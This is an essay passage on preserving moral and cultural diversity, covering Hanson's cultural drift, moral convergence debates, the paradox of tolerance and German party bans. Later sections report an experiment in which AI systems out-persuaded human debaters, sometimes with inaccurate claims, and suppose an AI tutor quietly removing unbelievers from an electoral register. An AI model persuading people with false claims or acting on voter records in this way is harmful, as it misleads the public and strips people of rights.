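Hanson's leading example of a norm gone wrong is low fertility. A culture whose members have too few children to replace themselves will shrink unless it recruits outsiders, even if it is attractive in other ways. He projects that the world's population and economy will peak and decline, that innovation will stop, and that small, fertile religious groups such as the Amish will eventually take over, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. He admits on Overcoming Bias that this projection is naive, but considers it more likely than any other specific scenario.

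Low birth rates show that a culture isn't replacing its members, but they don't show that a lack of rival cultures is the cause. Contraception, longer schooling and expensive housing might reduce births even in a world with thousands of cultures. Fertility is only part of Hanson's case. In Overcoming Bias' *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, he says his primary evidence is the change in the four conditions since earlier centuries.

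Hanson's prediction that innovation will end is also doubtful. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay based partly on an interview with Hanson, calls this the weakest part of his argument. It points out that the economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson cites, says his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, leading scholars of cultural evolution, think that specialised scientific institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing if it came soon enough, but he expects AI civilisations to suffer from cultural drift as well.

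### Drift or directed change

Several readers of Overcoming Bias object to the word "drift". They argue that if individuals gain by ignoring norms that help their group, the change has a direction, and selection at the individual level is causing it. Another reader makes a similar point about ideas. People with fewer children have more time to spread their opinions, so opinions that discourage childbearing have an advantage.

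Hanson's definition accounts for part of this objection. On The Jim Rutt Show, he uses "drift" for any cultural change that neither follows a programme already tested by evolution nor results from some cultures outcompeting others. He also expects some drift to be predictable. He thinks that as pressure on farming societies relaxes, people are returning to foragers' ways, with more leisure and promiscuity and less war, religion and self-control. According to a reply on Overcoming Bias, even random changes need not average out to zero.

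The objection still affects which remedy to choose. If norms had only drifted at random, a society might be able to restore an old norm and keep it. But if a new norm had spread because it was catchy, it would displace the old one again, even in a world with many cultures, unless those cultures had little contact with one another.

### Restoring selection or replacing it

Some of Hanson's remedies would bring back the old conditions. One would split the world into dozens of insular cultures that still traded but had far less travel and conversation between them. He also lists a return to premodern levels of war or poverty, while acknowledging that this would do severe harm.

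Overcoming Bias' *Four Culture Fixes* focuses on other options. People could found fertile, insular communities that keep more of modern culture than the Amish do. Governments could let for-profit firms run parts of life now legally closed to them, including government itself, and let investors pay parents to raise profitable children. Betting markets could estimate how much influence a group will have in a century or two, and the group could reward its leaders when the estimate rises. Since few people care about such long-term influence, a large group could instead adopt a sacred goal that the collapse of civilisation would delay, such as having a million people live in space.

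In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson sets aside splitting up the world because he considers it terrible or infeasible. He now prefers to replace accidental variation and selection with deliberate steering towards adaptive values. This is largely no longer a case for variety, because cultures need rivals only while nobody can tell in advance which norms will last. But a government that wrongly believed it could tell would spread its error to everyone it governed, which is the danger the portfolio argument guards against.

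### Surviving and being good

A norm can also be terrible and still help a culture survive. A reader of Overcoming Bias lists ritual killing, pogroms and denying education to women among the customs that deep cultural diversity once included. Slavery persisted through the centuries of strong selection that Hanson describes. Selection removed norms that damaged a group's own prospects, but a norm that harmed only the group's slaves could survive for a thousand years. Hanson included the abolition of slavery in a list of 32 modern trends that he asked people to rate for maladaptiveness. He didn't claim that abolition was maladaptive, but his theory doesn't rule that out.

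Hanson answers that lineages with maladaptive behaviour disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve anything needs them to survive. Survival is necessary for that, but it doesn't guarantee that what they achieve is worthwhile. Values can also outlive a lineage if other people adopt them. Christianity, Hanson's own example, spread by conversion as well as births.

The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* argues that if the Amish replace liberal societies, selection is working as it should, so Hanson's complaint must come from attachment to liberal values. Hanson agrees in the comments that he wants to save things people value in their present culture, just as Romans who liked theirs should have tried to prevent its fall. In *Four Culture Fixes*, he names democracy, gender equality and open inquiry among the things at risk. Saving them is a reasonable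 aim, but it doesn't follow from cultural selection. Nothing Human suspects that the reasoning is circular, since people would be protecting treasured values from natural selection when resisting selection is supposedly what is killing their culture.

### Whether to save a dying village

Suppose a farming village of 300 people shares its harvest equally and makes every decision by talking until everyone agrees. It harms nobody, and anyone may leave, and most young people do. The government could keep the village alive by paying for its school.

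A supporter of the portfolio argument would ask how much the village's values differ from those that survive elsewhere, and whether outsiders could revive them from written records. If the values are distinctive and hard to revive, the school may be cheap insurance. The money would do more good elsewhere if fifty similar villages were thriving.

Berlin's pluralism gives the government a reason to pay even if no one can learn anything from the village, because the village's kind of equality may be a real good that few other places have. But the government has other goods to pay for, and Berlin doesn't explain how to rank them.

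Leibo and colleagues would look at how the village and the wider society treat each other. If the school used an AI tutor that taught children to settle every dispute by majority vote, the villagers should be able to change it. But if young people simply prefer the city, there is little conflict to manage, and their framework gives no clear reason to pay.

Hanson's theory counts against the subsidy, because selection works only if failing cultures are allowed to fail. His advice might change, though, if the villagers had large families and lost their children only because city life carried more prestige. He thinks the elite's marks of status are drifting too, so the village could be better adapted than the culture absorbing it. In that case, he would want the village to become more insular, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn from it and for its children to leave.

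## The case that good moral inquiry should end in agreement

Someone who expects moral inquiry to end in agreement would ask whether the farming village is right to share its harvest equally. If it is, other communities should eventually see why and do the same, and if it isn't, the subsidised school is helping to preserve a mistake. On this view, a world with many value systems is like a world with many theories of disease, most of them false. Medicine lost little when doctors stopped blaming illness on an imbalance of four bodily fluids.

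Moral truth could exist without people ever agreeing on it. One particular tree had a definite number of leaves on the day Caesar died, but historians will never agree on the number because nobody can find it out. Agreement should follow only if careful reflection tends to lead people towards moral truth and they can correct for the self-interest, ignorance and upbringing that mislead them.

### Parfit's mountain

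The philosopher Derek Parfit spent much of his career defending this hope. He ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by saying that non-religious ethics was a very young subject and that people might one day agree about it as they do about mathematics. By *On What Matters* (2011), disagreement troubled him more. He thought that if people hold conflicting views, and none has reason to think their own judgement better than the others', they should all doubt their views and may have to doubt that anyone could be right.

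Parfit's reply was the Convergence Claim. A reader's summary of the book, *outline for presentation, Nov. 5* (2013), lists its conditions: everyone knows the relevant non-moral facts, uses the same concepts, understands and carefully reflects on the arguments, and is free from distorting influences. He predicted that under these conditions people would have similar beliefs about what matters. This is an empirical claim, but like the Axiom of Rational Convergence, it concerns conditions that nobody has met. It would also become empty if its defenders treated continued disagreement as proof that somebody's thinking was distorted.

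Parfit did offer some evidence, by arguing that three rival traditions in ethics support the same principles. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept. Rule consequentialists look for those whose general acceptance would make things go best. Contractualists, following T. M. Scanlon, look for those that nobody could reasonably reject. *Are We climbing the same mountain?* (Crisp, 2020) explains that, for Parfit, the only principles everyone could rationally choose are those that make things go best, and nobody could reasonably reject these because no other principles pass this test. Parfit concluded that the three groups had been "climbing the mountain on different sides".

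In a review of *On What Matters* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Crisp objects that the argument depends on Parfit's own views about reasons, which Kantians may not share. Parfit has then shown only that rule consequentialism agrees with a principle that many Kantians don't hold and that he prefers by standards they may reject. Crisp adds that most consequentialists judge individual acts by their results and have little interest in rules, so the agreement leaves out one of the largest groups.

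Crisp also separates agreement about which acts are right from agreement about why. A believer who thinks lying is wrong because God forbids it can agree in practice with an atheist who thinks it is simply wrong. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* considers how an anti-realist could use Parfit's result: if three theories give the same verdicts for different reasons, the verdicts don't settle which theory is true, and perhaps no further fact does either. Parfit's argument gives some reason to think opposed traditions can be closer than they look. But all three theories come from modern Western philosophy, so even if the argument succeeded completely, it would be little evidence about value systems that began elsewhere.

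### The long liberal trend

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Michael Huemer argues that societies have been converging for centuries on liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to needless violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Slavery, once widely accepted, is now illegal in every country. By modern standards there were no democracies in 1800, and now about half of all countries are democratic. Attitudes to torture, conquest and the position of women have moved in the same direction.

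Huemer thinks that explanations of the spread of liberal values fail if they leave out moral truth. Genes change too slowly to explain it. American racial segregation, for example, ended in the 1960s without any relevant change in the gene pool. Separate historical explanations for each reform, such as that industry made slavery less profitable, leave it a coincidence that so many reforms fit one moral outlook. He thinks instead that liberal values are correct and people have gradually noticed. He compares this with growing agreement in science. The ancient Egyptians had a story in which Sky and Moisture mated to produce the Earth, while astronomers in Egypt and Japan now give the same account of how it formed.

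Huemer also describes how moral progress could happen even if nobody sees far ahead. A few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but could not accept tolerating atheists. Once a society had accepted Locke's view, later reformers could extend tolerance further. Huemer expects reformers to do well in debate because they tend to be more rational than their opponents and to have influential jobs.

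Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) suggests how moral reasoning might lead people towards agreement. People who defend their conduct to their group have to give reasons that don't simply favour themselves. Once they accept that their own interests count no more than a neighbour's, it is hard to explain why a neighbour's should count more than a stranger's, or a human's more than an animal's. Singer compares reason to an escalator, which can take people further than they meant to go. But consistency alone doesn't determine which conclusion they reach. Someone who sees no moral difference between dogs and pigs could stop eating pigs or start eating dogs. Choosing between these requires a further moral judgement, and realists and anti-realists disagree about whether such judgements track a truth.

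Huemer's coincidence is also less striking than it looks, because the reforms were not independent. The campaigns against slavery and for women's votes shared arguments and often members, and governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after living through the same war. People had condemned slavery long before any large slave society abolished it, so recognising that it was wrong cannot have been enough to end it.

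In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer three other explanations of the trend. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave, and other values could easily have spread instead, for example if China had industrialised first. Liberal societies may have an advantage in industrial economies, in which case the trend could stop once human labour has no economic value. Or trade and the fear of war may have encouraged countries to conform. They also repeat MacAskill's point that people tend to see whichever values won as progress. Huemer replies to this last point that we would expect evolution and culture to make people favour their own group. Liberalism opposes that bias, which suggests that reflection contributed to the trend, though this doesn't address the economic explanation.

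The record is also more mixed than Huemer suggests when he says it is difficult to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that imprisonment has grown. A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might object to small families. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would have over a billion people, and most of them would presumably be glad to be alive.

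Their best objection applies even if Huemer is right about the past. Many groups won better treatment by arguing, striking and protesting on their own behalf, but chickens can't do that. Engineers might design digital minds that never complain about servitude, and people who will never exist can't complain about not existing. A process that reliably corrected past errors might still miss errors about these cases. The liberal trend needs an explanation, but moral truth isn't clearly a better one than the alternatives.

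### Disagreements that better information could settle

Many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may both want to spare the dying from pain and protect vulnerable patients, yet disagree about euthanasia because one expects legalisation to put pressure on the old and the other doesn't. Good evidence could lead them to agree. Other disputes rest on mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if somebody pointed them out.

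AI advisers might settle many disagreements of both kinds. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares great philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs because they can only just manage to do philosophy at all. Minds better suited to philosophy might do much better. With enough computing power, each person could run billions of simulated reflections from different starting assumptions, each equivalent to millions of years of thought.

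Practical experience can also change a value system. The online essay *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* gives the example of China's government urging Cuba's to adopt market reforms. If a policy rests on a false belief about what works, people who pay attention to the results will probably abandon it. The essay defines a moral endpoint as a position that allows no further progress by its own standards, and suggests that several endpoints would probably survive any amount of learning. Two people who agree on every fact could still differ. One who cares only about preventing suffering could consistently prefer a universe without life, while one who thinks that life's joys outweigh its sorrows would want the universe full of happy beings.

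The argument from factual disagreement is sound, but it supports only partial convergence. Nobody knows how much disagreement would remain if factual errors were corrected. People would also have to want advice that could change their views. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. A religious believer or an environmentalist might similarly want an AI adviser that reasons only within their existing commitments.

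### What agreement would have to achieve

According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, a confident believer in convergence has to expect widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, or WAM-convergence. This means that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good and would be significantly motivated to bring it about. They need to want what is good, whatever it turns out to be. Alice lacks this motive if she helps the poor because she thinks it is best, but would carry on after learning that something else was better.

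They don't think present agreement makes such convergence likely. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who values pleasure, and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure diseases. But if they could redesign minds, the hedonist might choose undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, and the two would want very different worlds. This step of the argument holds, because agreement about means is weak evidence of agreement about ends. Outward agreement may also come from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

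They also say that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Similarly, people whose moral views are close now may not stay close as they reflect more. But reflection won't necessarily drive them apart, because walkers who can all see the same mountain, and want to climb it, will end up together. Realists and anti-realists dispute whether morality has anything like that mountain.

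If moral realism is true, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect more agreement in belief but worry about motivation. The truth might strike most people as weird or even alien. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning claims that would require large sacrifices. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and ignore it, as many people think they ought to give more to charity and don't. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that, after endless reflection, they would conclude they should spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway.

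One way to close this gap is to argue that rationality shapes desires as well as beliefs. Michael Smith took this approach in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that fully rational people would converge in what they wanted. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says his original account of how reason can criticise basic desires was wrong, though he thinks an account based on the nature of agency is more promising.

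Great wealth might also help, because someone with millions of times today's income could satisfy every ordinary want and still have nearly everything left for doing good. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this would probably increase altruistic spending, but they doubt that most spending would become altruistic. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Selfish wants can also keep growing. For example, someone might want to collect galaxies.

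The worry about an alien truth is strongest if people have to make permanent decisions soon after superintelligent AI arrives. Given centuries, Huemer's reformers could gradually make a strange idea familiar, as they did with tolerating atheists. Neither Moorhouse and MacAskill nor the realist has proved whether the truth is too strange for this to work.

Anti-realism causes a different problem, because people who reflect well may still end up with different values. Moorhouse and MacAskill say ethics has many "free parameters", settings that neither logic nor facts can fix. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to move from them. Shared human nature might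 narrow the range, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare full agreement to two people picking the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

This is a good reason for anti-realists not to expect exact agreement. Whether they need exact agreement depends on a premise from an earlier essay in the series, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value available. Someone who thinks many futures would be almost equally good can accept all the free parameters and still expect people to agree closely enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence, in which a minority finds the right view and bargains with everyone else.

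### How much variety each view needs

A realist who expects moral inquiry to succeed has no reason to want disagreement to last forever, but has good reason to want it while inquiry continues. On Huemer's account, moral progress depends on dissenters, so a society that silenced dissenters such as Locke would not make any.

Crisp gives a more personal reason, based on a test from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. If someone rejects my moral belief, and I have no reason to think their judgement worse than mine, Crisp thinks I should suspend judgement for now. He wants philosophers to spend less time defending their positions and more time learning from people with radically different ones. He imagines equally experienced cavers who are lost and disagree about the way out. They are more likely to escape if each looks for flaws in their own plan and merits in the others' than if each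 argues only for their own.

Crisp values people with radically different views, whereas Huemer's reformers succeed by holding views fairly close to their neighbours'. These ideas are compatible, because a very different value system may help people notice an error that only a more familiar reformer could persuade them to correct. But people can have these benefits without every community surviving. A realist could let a value system disappear once people had understood its arguments and found them mistaken. It is hard to know when that has happened, because people may feel just as sure when they have agreed on a mistake. A cautious realist would therefore preserve some rival value systems for longer than a perfectly informed one would.

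Anti-realists can reach very different conclusions. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another exactly when the speaker prefers it. Other people's value systems then can't show that the speaker's basic preferences are mistaken, and the speaker has reason to protect those systems only out of liking for them, or for the sake of peace and trade. This view seems to recommend seeking power for oneself. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still gain only about a millionth of the value of total control. They think the person could do more good in a world where values converge, by slightly improving humanity's chances of surviving or flourishing, and so should mostly act as if values do converge.

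A subjectivist who trusts ideal reflection has more use for variety. People don't know what they would value after reflecting, and other ways of life may help them find out. Since they may reach different conclusions, variety would remain valuable after inquiry ends, and locking in one person's ideal would override everyone else's. Berlin's pluralism also allows for lasting variety, even though he believed in objective values. Parfit left room for both moral truth and lasting variety when he suggested that some moral questions might have true answers and others might not.

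These views also differ about what is lost when a value system dies out. If reflection leads people from many starting points to the same truth, others can eventually rediscover whatever that system got right, so the ability to keep reflecting matters more than any particular tradition. If reflection doesn't do this, some values may be reachable only from the tradition that held them. Someone undecided between these views therefore has a reason to preserve variety, since losing a value system might be permanent while keeping one might only delay agreement. But the delay can be terrible for the victims of a mistaken value system, as it was for people who remained enslaved while their societies argued about slavery.

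## The paradox of tolerance and the limits on intolerant value systems

*Toleration* means putting up with views or practices one judges wrong although one could suppress them. A mistaken value system can still leave room for better ones, but defenders of limits on toleration worry about systems that wouldn't, because some of the people toleration protects would abolish it if they came to power.

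### Popper's endnote

The philosopher Karl Popper named the paradox of tolerance in an endnote to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a society tolerates even the intolerant without limit, and won't defend itself against them, they will destroy both the tolerant and tolerance itself. Many people know the argument from a cartoon on social media. Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* compares the cartoon with Popper's original.

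Popper immediately adds a restriction. *On the Paradox of Tolerance* quotes him as saying that suppressing intolerant philosophies "would certainly be unwise" as long as people can counter them by rational argument and public opinion keeps them in check. He reserves the right to use force because the intolerant may refuse to argue. Their leaders may tell them that argument is deceptive and teach them to answer it with "fists or pistols".

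The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, concludes that Popper did not advocate censorship. This fits the passage about argument, but the note's last lines, which Deeshaa's *Karl Popper on the Limits of Tolerance* (2015) reproduces, are harsher. There Popper places any movement that preaches intolerance outside the law and wants incitement to intolerance to be a crime, like incitement to murder. The two passages are consistent only if "preaching" and "incitement" mean more than stating an intolerant opinion. Popper doesn't say what more they mean, and Mounk notes that Popper barely returned to the subject.

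### Rawls and the intolerant sect

John Rawls set a clearer test in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines a sect that rejects equal liberty and asks whether tolerant sects may suppress it. He argues that the sect would have no right to complain about being suppressed, because people can complain only about violations of principles they accept. But this doesn't give others a right to suppress it. The tolerant may limit its freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, and that of free institutions, is in danger.

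Suppose a peaceful sect of 200 people forbids its members to read anything written by outsiders. Popper's reason for reserving the right to use force seems to apply, since the sect refuses to argue. Rawls would leave it alone because it threatens nobody. He would worry more about a sect that debates openly but is collecting weapons.

Another of Rawls's reasons for patience is that people who live under just institutions tend to become attached to them, so members of an intolerant sect should gradually lose their intolerance. He makes an exception for a sect that starts out so strong, or grows so fast, that this can't happen in time. He thinks philosophy alone cannot settle what to do about such a sect.

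### Militant democracy in Germany

The constitutional lawyer Karl Loewenstein, who left Germany after the Nazis took power, thought democracies had been patient for too long. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) observed that fascists already ruled more areas and peoples than remained under constitutional government. He wanted democracies to ban antidemocratic parties and their militias, restrict speech and assembly, and set up a political police.

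West Germany adopted part of this programme. Its constitution lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". The court banned the Socialist Reich Party, which closely resembled the Nazi party, in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (2018) reports that support for the Communists plummeted during the case. The court banned them anyway, because it held at the time that a party's aims could justify a ban even if the party had no prospect of achieving them.

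The court changed its mind in 2017, in a case about the National Democratic Party (NPD). According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans, resembled the Nazis and worked systematically toward its aims. But it had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, and the judges unanimously refused to ban it. They held that a ban is not a way to prohibit views, and that it requires weighty signs that a party might succeed. They left threats and violence by NPD members to the police and criminal courts. Parliament then amended the constitution so that the court could cut off public funding to such a party. As the court announced in *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), the renamed party lost that funding for six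 years.

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, is far too large for the same defence. It won 20.8% of the vote in 2025, according to Lidovky.cz's *Kontrarozvědka zatím nesmí vést AfD jako prokazatelně extremistickou, rozhodl soud*. Among its opponents, Social Democrats favour a ban, while conservatives would rather win its voters back with good policies, which is close to Popper's preference for argument. The party's character is also disputed. Towfigh Nia (2026), in *German legal opinion says far-right AfD party is unconstitutional*, describes a 1,500-page study by a German civil rights organisation which concluded that a ban would probably succeed. But dpa-AFX's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026) reports that in February a court provisionally stopped the domestic intelligence service from classing the party as confirmed extremist. The judges were satisfied that some people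 in the AfD were working against the democratic order, but not that these people defined the party as a whole.

A ban on an antidemocratic party may be unnecessary while the party is weak and too late once it is strong. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* describes a hypothetical antidemocratic party with 15 of the 100 seats in a parliament and no chance of joining a government. The risk to democracy alone might not justify a ban yet, but it might already be too late for one if the party's many supporters could resist or turn to violence. Turkey waited until the Refah party was in a coalition government before dissolving it, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision.

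Germany's record shows that judges can find a party's values abhorrent and still refuse to ban it. It doesn't show that bans save democracies, because the Communists were already weak in 1956 and German democracy might well have survived without either of the court's two bans.

### Why a hedge needs a limit

Someone who wants to preserve moral diversity as a hedge has a reason to limit toleration even without condemning any particular view. If the adherents of one value system destroy all the others, humanity can no longer adopt any of those others. The intolerant system might be the right one, but if it weren't, nobody could correct the mistake.

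In the earlier invented example of 20 equally likely value systems, the chance that at least one is close to right is about 64%. It falls to 5% if an intolerant system eliminates the rest, and to about 62% if a government eliminates the intolerant system first, leaving 19. On these numbers, suppression is worthwhile whenever the intolerant system has more than about a 3% chance of taking over.

Persecutors could use a threshold that low to justify almost anything. But the calculation leaves out the danger of giving a government the power to suppress. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the government later uses this power against everyone else, so that again only one system survives. Suppression is then worthwhile only if the intolerant system has more than about a 13% chance of taking over.

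The calculation assumes that the government destroys the intolerant value system completely. If the government only prevents the adherents from forcing their values on others, the system survives and remains available in the unlikely event that it is right. A hedger should therefore want the narrowest limit that keeps the other systems safe.

### Who decides what is intolerant

One of Loewenstein's own success stories shows how easily the power can go wrong. *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* gives Finland as its first example of what militant democracy can achieve. Nationalists and liberals there passed constitutional reforms that eventually barred "subversive" parties, in practice the Communists, from public office. The reforms were meant to stop extremists, but they passed over the Social Democrats' opposition and under pressure from the Lapua movement, a nationalist and semi-fascist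 group that had intimidated the Communists.

A dominant group can also sincerely mistake dissent for a threat. Locke refused to tolerate atheists because he believed that oaths and promises could not bind them, a danger that turned out to be imaginary. In 1965 the philosopher Herbert Marcuse called for intolerance towards movements of the right and toleration of movements of the left. Each side's freedom would then depend on who applied the rule. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, argues that Loewenstein's model is a form of conservatism that can itself harm democracy.

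Rawls's test offers some protection because it requires evidence of danger, not just of intolerance. The German system adds a court that must hear the accused party and publish its reasons. Neither would restrain a government that controlled its judges or invented emergencies. But it is much easier to call an unpopular community intolerant than to show that it could take over the country.

### Whether argument can still keep intolerance in check

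Popper's condition for leaving intolerant views alone depends on who wins arguments, and AI may be changing who wins them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations.

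In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders, including debating champions who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

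| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21 pence.

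The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Earlier experiments also suggest that factual claims account for much of the persuasion, including ones with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland that *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

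This is a problem for Popper's safeguard, which relies on false claims losing. An intolerant movement with a more capable AI than its opponents might win arguments it should lose. But the conversations were about ordinary policy questions, so the results don't show that AI can persuade people to abolish their neighbours' rights. Each conversation also presented only one side, whereas Popper expected other people to reply. Two equally capable AI systems might cancel each other out. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. They leave open whether repeated conversations would make the AI's effect last, which matters for a movement whose members might consult its AI every day.

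Equal access wouldn't remove every danger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the best models could tilt public debate by deciding which positions those models will argue for. A company that refused to help intolerant movements would be limiting them without a court, a hearing or any test of whether they were dangerous, and it could refuse harmless but unpopular communities too. Cheap persuasion could also help small groups of activists compete with richer rivals, so it might protect minorities or overwhelm them.

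### Movements with their own models

An intolerant movement could avoid a company's restrictions by training its own model or retraining a released one. Every member could then use the model as a tutor to answer doubts at any hour. Popper feared leaders who forbid their followers to listen to argument, but this movement's leaders might not have to forbid anything, because members would hear a reply to each objection before they met anyone who believed it. A small peaceful community could also use its own model to keep its traditions alive, so a general ban on such models would harm some of the value systems that a hedge is supposed to preserve.

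AI also makes it riskier to ignore a movement just because it is small. The German court declined to ban the NPD partly because the party was weakly organised and had limited ability to campaign. AI systems could write such a party's publicity, raise its money and talk to millions of voters at once, even if it never recruited another member.

If AI systems could vote, a movement could also gain supporters by copying them. Suppose a movement has 6,000 members in a country with 60 million other voters. If it doubled every 20 years through large families, it would need 14 doublings, or about 280 years, to outnumber everyone else. Over that time, many generations of its children might gradually convert in the way Rawls describes. If it doubled every month by copying AI voters, it would need only 14 months, and it could design the copies never to change their minds.

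A country could deny votes to digital copies, but this might wrong those that have moral status. It could instead give each community a fixed number of votes, however many copies it made, but this would preserve the current balance of power. Under either rule, an intolerant movement's copies could still work, earn money and bargain on its behalf, to the extent that it could afford the computing power. A rule would be harder to abuse if the country adopted it for every community before anyone knew whose copies would multiply fastest.

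Rawls and the German court both assume that people will notice a danger while they can still stop it. Fast copying would shorten the time they have to do so, and a small group with the means to cause mass casualties might leave them no time at all. Governments would then have to act on how fast a movement could grow as well as on its present size. But growth forecasts are weaker evidence than election results, and a government looking for an excuse could easily exaggerate them.

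### Holding, teaching and imposing a view

The risk of abuse is smaller if governments distinguish having an intolerant belief from acting on it. Suppose a religious movement believes that unbelievers should not be allowed to vote. A member who says so over dinner is only holding an intolerant view, and on Rawls's test the state should leave that person alone. If the movement publishes an AI tutor that explains why unbelievers should not vote, it is teaching the view. Other people should answer it, and the state should still not suppress it unless the teaching turns into incitement or the movement becomes a real danger to everyone else's freedom. If members threaten unbelievers outside a polling station, they are imposing the view, and the police should stop them however small the movement is. (A community that imposes rules only on its own members raises a separate question, about whether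 they can leave.)

A movement can go from teaching its values to imposing them without any violence. If it lawfully won a majority in an election, it could take away unbelievers' right to vote and make sure that it never lost again. A constitution can guard against this by putting equal voting rights beyond the reach of any majority, as Germany's does with the basic principles of democracy. This protection is itself a small lock-in, and an instance of MacAskill's lock-in paradox.

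AI makes the boundary between teaching a doctrine and acting on it harder to police, because one model can do both. If an official connected a movement's AI tutor to the electoral register, the tutor could quietly remove unbelievers, even though the doctrine it was trained on had not changed. A state that wants to prevent this without censoring the movement should control which public systems the model can operate, and leave adherents free to teach.

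## What counts as meaningful variety, and how to measure it

The calculation about suppressing an intolerant system assumed that losing any one of 20 value systems would be equally serious. But value systems differ in how many people hold them and in how much they resemble one another. Ecologists have long faced the same problem when comparing the diversity of forests, and their methods can also be used for value systems.

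### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, separates three properties that people combine when they talk about diversity. *Variety* is the number of types, *balance* is how evenly the members of a population divide among those types, and *disparity* is how different the types are from one another. An increase in any one of these makes the population more diverse if the other two stay the same.

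A count of cultures measures only variety. Stirling points out that an ecological community with twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. A count also depends on where somebody draws the boundaries, so the number of cultures could rise simply because an anthropologist split one category in two. Renewable energy can be counted as one source of electricity or half a dozen, and Protestantism as one value system or hundreds.

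Balance matters as well. A country that gets 90% of its energy from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than a country with an equal mix of three more similar ones. Stirling combines the three properties in one formula:

D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of the population belonging to type i, dᵢⱼ is the difference between types i and j, and the sum runs over every pair of different types. Stirling doesn't think any formula can settle how diverse something is, because people disagree about which differences matter and how much weight to give balance. He recommends repeating the calculation under several of these views to see whether the answer changes.

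### The effective number of value systems

Stirling's D is hard to interpret by itself. Ecologists often use a *Hill number* instead, which converts an uneven population into an equivalent number of equally common types:

D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q))

The parameter q controls how much rare types count. At q = 0 the formula counts the types, and as q rises, common types increasingly determine the result. The formula is undefined at q = 1, so ecologists use its limit there. Twenty equally common value systems have an effective number of 20 whatever q is.

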